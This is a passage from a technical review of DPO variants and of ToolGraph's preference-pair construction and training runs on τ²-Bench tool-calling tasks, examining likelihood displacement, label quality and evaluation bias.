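In the example with $\phi_w = (1, 0)$ and $\phi_l = (2, 1)$, the chosen action now changes by 1 − 2f and the rejected one by 2 − 5f. At f = 0.95 the chosen action still falls by 0.9. It stops falling at f = 0.5, but the gap then grows by only 0.5 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues prove that if the two gradients have a positive inner product, a factor below 1 leaves the chosen answer more likely after one training step than DPO would. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs they examined with Llama 3-8B. The gap grows less than under DPO only if the inner product is smaller than $\|\phi_l\|^2$, as it was in 81.7% of the pairs.

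The trade-off produced mixed results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a model scores from 1 to 10. For Llama 3-8B, three of the ten fixed values of $f$ beat DPO's score of 6.51, the best by 0.23 points, but none beat DPO for Qwen 2-7B. Letting $f$ vary during training helped in some runs.

Yang and colleagues also report that perplexity on unseen chosen answers was 4.5 with DPO-Shift and 19.0 with DPO, which means that the DPO-Shift model gave these answers much higher probability. This confirms that the method reduces displacement, but it doesn't show that the model's own answers were better. The value of f also needs to be chosen carefully, because at f = 1.05 the model soon produced unreadable text.

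Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the implicit reward itself. With $z$ as an action's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, their SquaredPO loss replaces DPO's $\beta\log z$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\beta\log z}{z}$$

At z = 0.1, this reward is ten times as negative as DPO's, so it heavily penalises a large fall in the chosen action's probability. The reward peaks at z ≈ 2.7, so in Davis's opening state, where "ask" starts at 15%, raising its probability above 41% would no longer reduce the loss. This limit may suit long replies better than short lists of decisions.

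The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Reddit summaries. After one, two and four passes through the data, the DPO model beat its starting point in 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7% of comparisons. SquaredPO stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it avoided DPO's decline but did not clearly improve the model. Pipano and colleagues did not tune the settings for their own loss.

They also tracked the likelihood of each chosen summary separately. Of the summaries that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. An early fall in likelihood may therefore be a good reason to stop a DPO run.

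Better training answers may help in a different way. Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with the best of several samples from the model, as ranked by a reward model. A model trained on these answers won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO, and a second round of replacement raised this to 58.6%. These comparisons measured answer quality, not whether the chosen answers stopped losing probability. They also show in theory how good samples strengthen the training signal, but the theory leaves out similarities between answers.

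### How ToolGraph finds its pairs

One set of agent experiments connects the chosen action's probability with task success. In June 2026, Tang presented ToolGraph in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. The agent uses Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The test has 375 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench: 50 for an airline, 114 each for retail and telecom, and 97 for a bank.

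ToolGraph maps the available tools by linking those that share a parameter, such as an order number, and weights each link by how often one tool followed the other in 532 successful attempts. It turns this map into planning advice in the agent's prompt. It also generates up to three candidate actions at each step and scores them, with penalties for repeated calls and for changing a booking before looking it up.

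The preference pairs come from the agent's own attempts. For each failed attempt, the software looks for a successful attempt at the same task and locates a point where the two took different actions:

1. It first looks for a similar state in a successful attempt. The two states must concern the same customer or order and the same kind of goal, and at least 40% of the known details must match.
2. If it finds none, it compares the two conversations message by message, using each message's role and first 50 characters, until they diverge.
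3. The successful attempt's next action becomes the chosen one, and the failed attempt's becomes the rejected one. Both follow the successful attempt's conversation up to that point.

Using one conversation for both actions satisfies DPO's requirement of a shared state, but it can create wrong labels, because the agent may never have taken the rejected action in that state. Suppose the agent fetched the details of Davis's pet bed twice in a failed attempt. If the second lookup is used as the rejected action at a point in a successful conversation where the agent hasn't fetched those details yet, a sensible call is labelled as rejected.

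A filter then checks each pair against τ²-Bench's record of correct actions, and removes it if the successful attempt already contained a mistake before the split or if the rejected action was correct. This removed 57% of candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking. In retail, therefore, more than half of the points where a success and a failure diverged were unreliable as training labels.

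The paper's pseudocode applies this filter only to pairs from the message-by-message method, so some pairs from similar states may not have been filtered. The same part of the procedure drops actions whose texts are more than 80% similar, which would exclude many pairs that differ in one argument. With a limit of five pairs per task, 161 pairs remained. A company with real customers would rarely have such a record of correct actions. Tang did not train a model on unfiltered pairs to measure the filter's effect.

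### Three training runs compared

Tang trained 16 versions, varying β, the learning rate and the number of steps, and gives details of three. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen action has the higher implicit reward. The rejected reward in the table is the chosen reward minus the gap.

| | Deployed version | Longer training | Longer and faster training |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
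| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 |
| Steps | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Chosen reward | +0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
| Rejected reward | −2.80 | −4.21 | −6.21 |
| Preference gap | 2.83 | 3.93 | 5.05 |
| Pair accuracy | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Effect on the agent | improved three of four areas | banking reward fell to 0.01 | severe losses in airline and retail |

The run with the largest gap and the highest pair accuracy severely damaged the agent, and a developer choosing by either number would have picked it. The chosen reward was positive only in the run that improved the agent.

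Even in that version, the rejected actions account for 99% of the gap. DPO hardly made the good actions more likely and mostly made the bad ones less likely. This is partly unavoidable when the model already favours the good action. An action that starts at a probability of 97% can gain at most 0.03 in log-probability.

The paper does not make clear how much less likely the chosen actions became. Its formula for the chosen reward leaves out β, and under that formula the reported value of −1.16 means they became about 69% less likely. If the value includes β, as implicit rewards normally do, the actions became about 2,300 times less likely.

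These runs are consistent with displacement harming an agent, but they don't isolate its effect. The damaged versions also trained for longer. With at least eight pairs per step, 100 steps is about five passes over the data and 150 is more than seven, so overfitting could have lowered both the chosen reward and the task scores. Among the three versions, a small gap would have identified the best one just as well as a positive chosen reward. Tang states that the pattern held across all 16 versions, but the paper doesn't give figures for the other 13.

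The chosen reward is more practical to monitor than the gap because zero is a natural warning threshold. A fall in the chosen reward also resembles the pattern in Deng and colleagues' search agents, where correct actions became less likely before the agents' reward fell. However, a single early reading can mislead. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models that take both images and text, DPO's chosen reward rose briefly before a long decline.

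Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If half the chosen actions gain 0.50 and the other half lose 0.44, the average is still +0.03. A negative value need not be harmful when the chosen action is a message, because the agent may be wording the same question differently. Sampling new actions in the same states would show whether the agent's decisions had changed and which actions had replaced those that became less likely.

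### Training and deployment prompts

An earlier version of the system failed for another reason. Tang trained it with the ordinary instructions but deployed it with ToolGraph's planning advice added to the prompt. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.349 to 0.296. For the later version, Tang put the same advice into the training prompts, and DPO then raised the reward from 0.338 to 0.355.

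The mismatch is a plausible cause. The prompt is part of the state, so DPO compared actions in states that the deployed agent never encountered. Advice such as "find the customer's identity first" can also change which mistakes the agent makes, and so which rejected actions are worth training on.

However, the later system also had other improvements, including link weights learned from successful attempts, which had been zero before. Training on the same pairs with and without the advice would separate these causes. A smaller mismatch may remain in the later version. The software accepted pairs of up to 8,192 tokens, but training used at most 4,096, so the longest conversations may have lost some text.

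### A gain of about six tasks

ToolGraph's map and scoring raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338 without changing the model. DPO added another 0.017, half as much, which is equivalent to about six more tasks out of 375.

| Area | No ToolGraph | ToolGraph | ToolGraph and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.713 |
| Retail | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Banking | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
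| All 375 tasks | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.355 |

In airline and retail, where DPO helped most, it improved the average result on 40 tasks and worsened it on 25. If DPO were equally likely to improve or worsen a result, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Tang ran the agent three times with ToolGraph and three times with DPO added, but only once without either, and reports no error bars.

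The choice of version adds an upward bias, because Tang deployed the one that scored highest on the same tasks. Suppose repeated tests of one version varied with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is plausible for 375 tasks attempted three times each. The best of 16 equally good versions would then score about 0.018 above their average by chance, as much as the whole gain from DPO. The true bias is probably smaller, because some versions were clearly damaged and had no real chance of scoring highest.

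The preference pairs and the link weights also came from attempts at the test tasks. Tang acknowledges this and describes the result as self-improvement within one benchmark. Tang also tested only one model, so these runs don't show whether the method would help with new tasks or a stronger agent. The damage in the failed runs is more convincing than the gain, because the collapses in banking and retail are much larger than the likely noise.

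### Telecom attempts that never reached an action

Telecom rewards stayed between 0.465 and 0.480 in all three setups. About half of the attempts used all 50 steps, and nearly all of these ended before the agent had tried to fix anything. The agent kept looking up one phone line after another. In about 95% of the attempts that reached their natural end, all of the agent's actions were correct.

Tang concludes that pairs from diverging attempts give no direct signal for a run that never reaches an action, and suggests SFT on demonstrations of when to stop gathering information. This weakness seems to come more from how ToolGraph builds its pairs than from preference pairs in general. In principle, a pair could start after the third lookup, with repairing the line as the chosen action and a fourth lookup as the rejected one. But τ²-Bench's record of correct actions may not mark the extra lookup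 as a mistake, so a program that builds such pairs would need another way to detect that the agent already had enough information to act.
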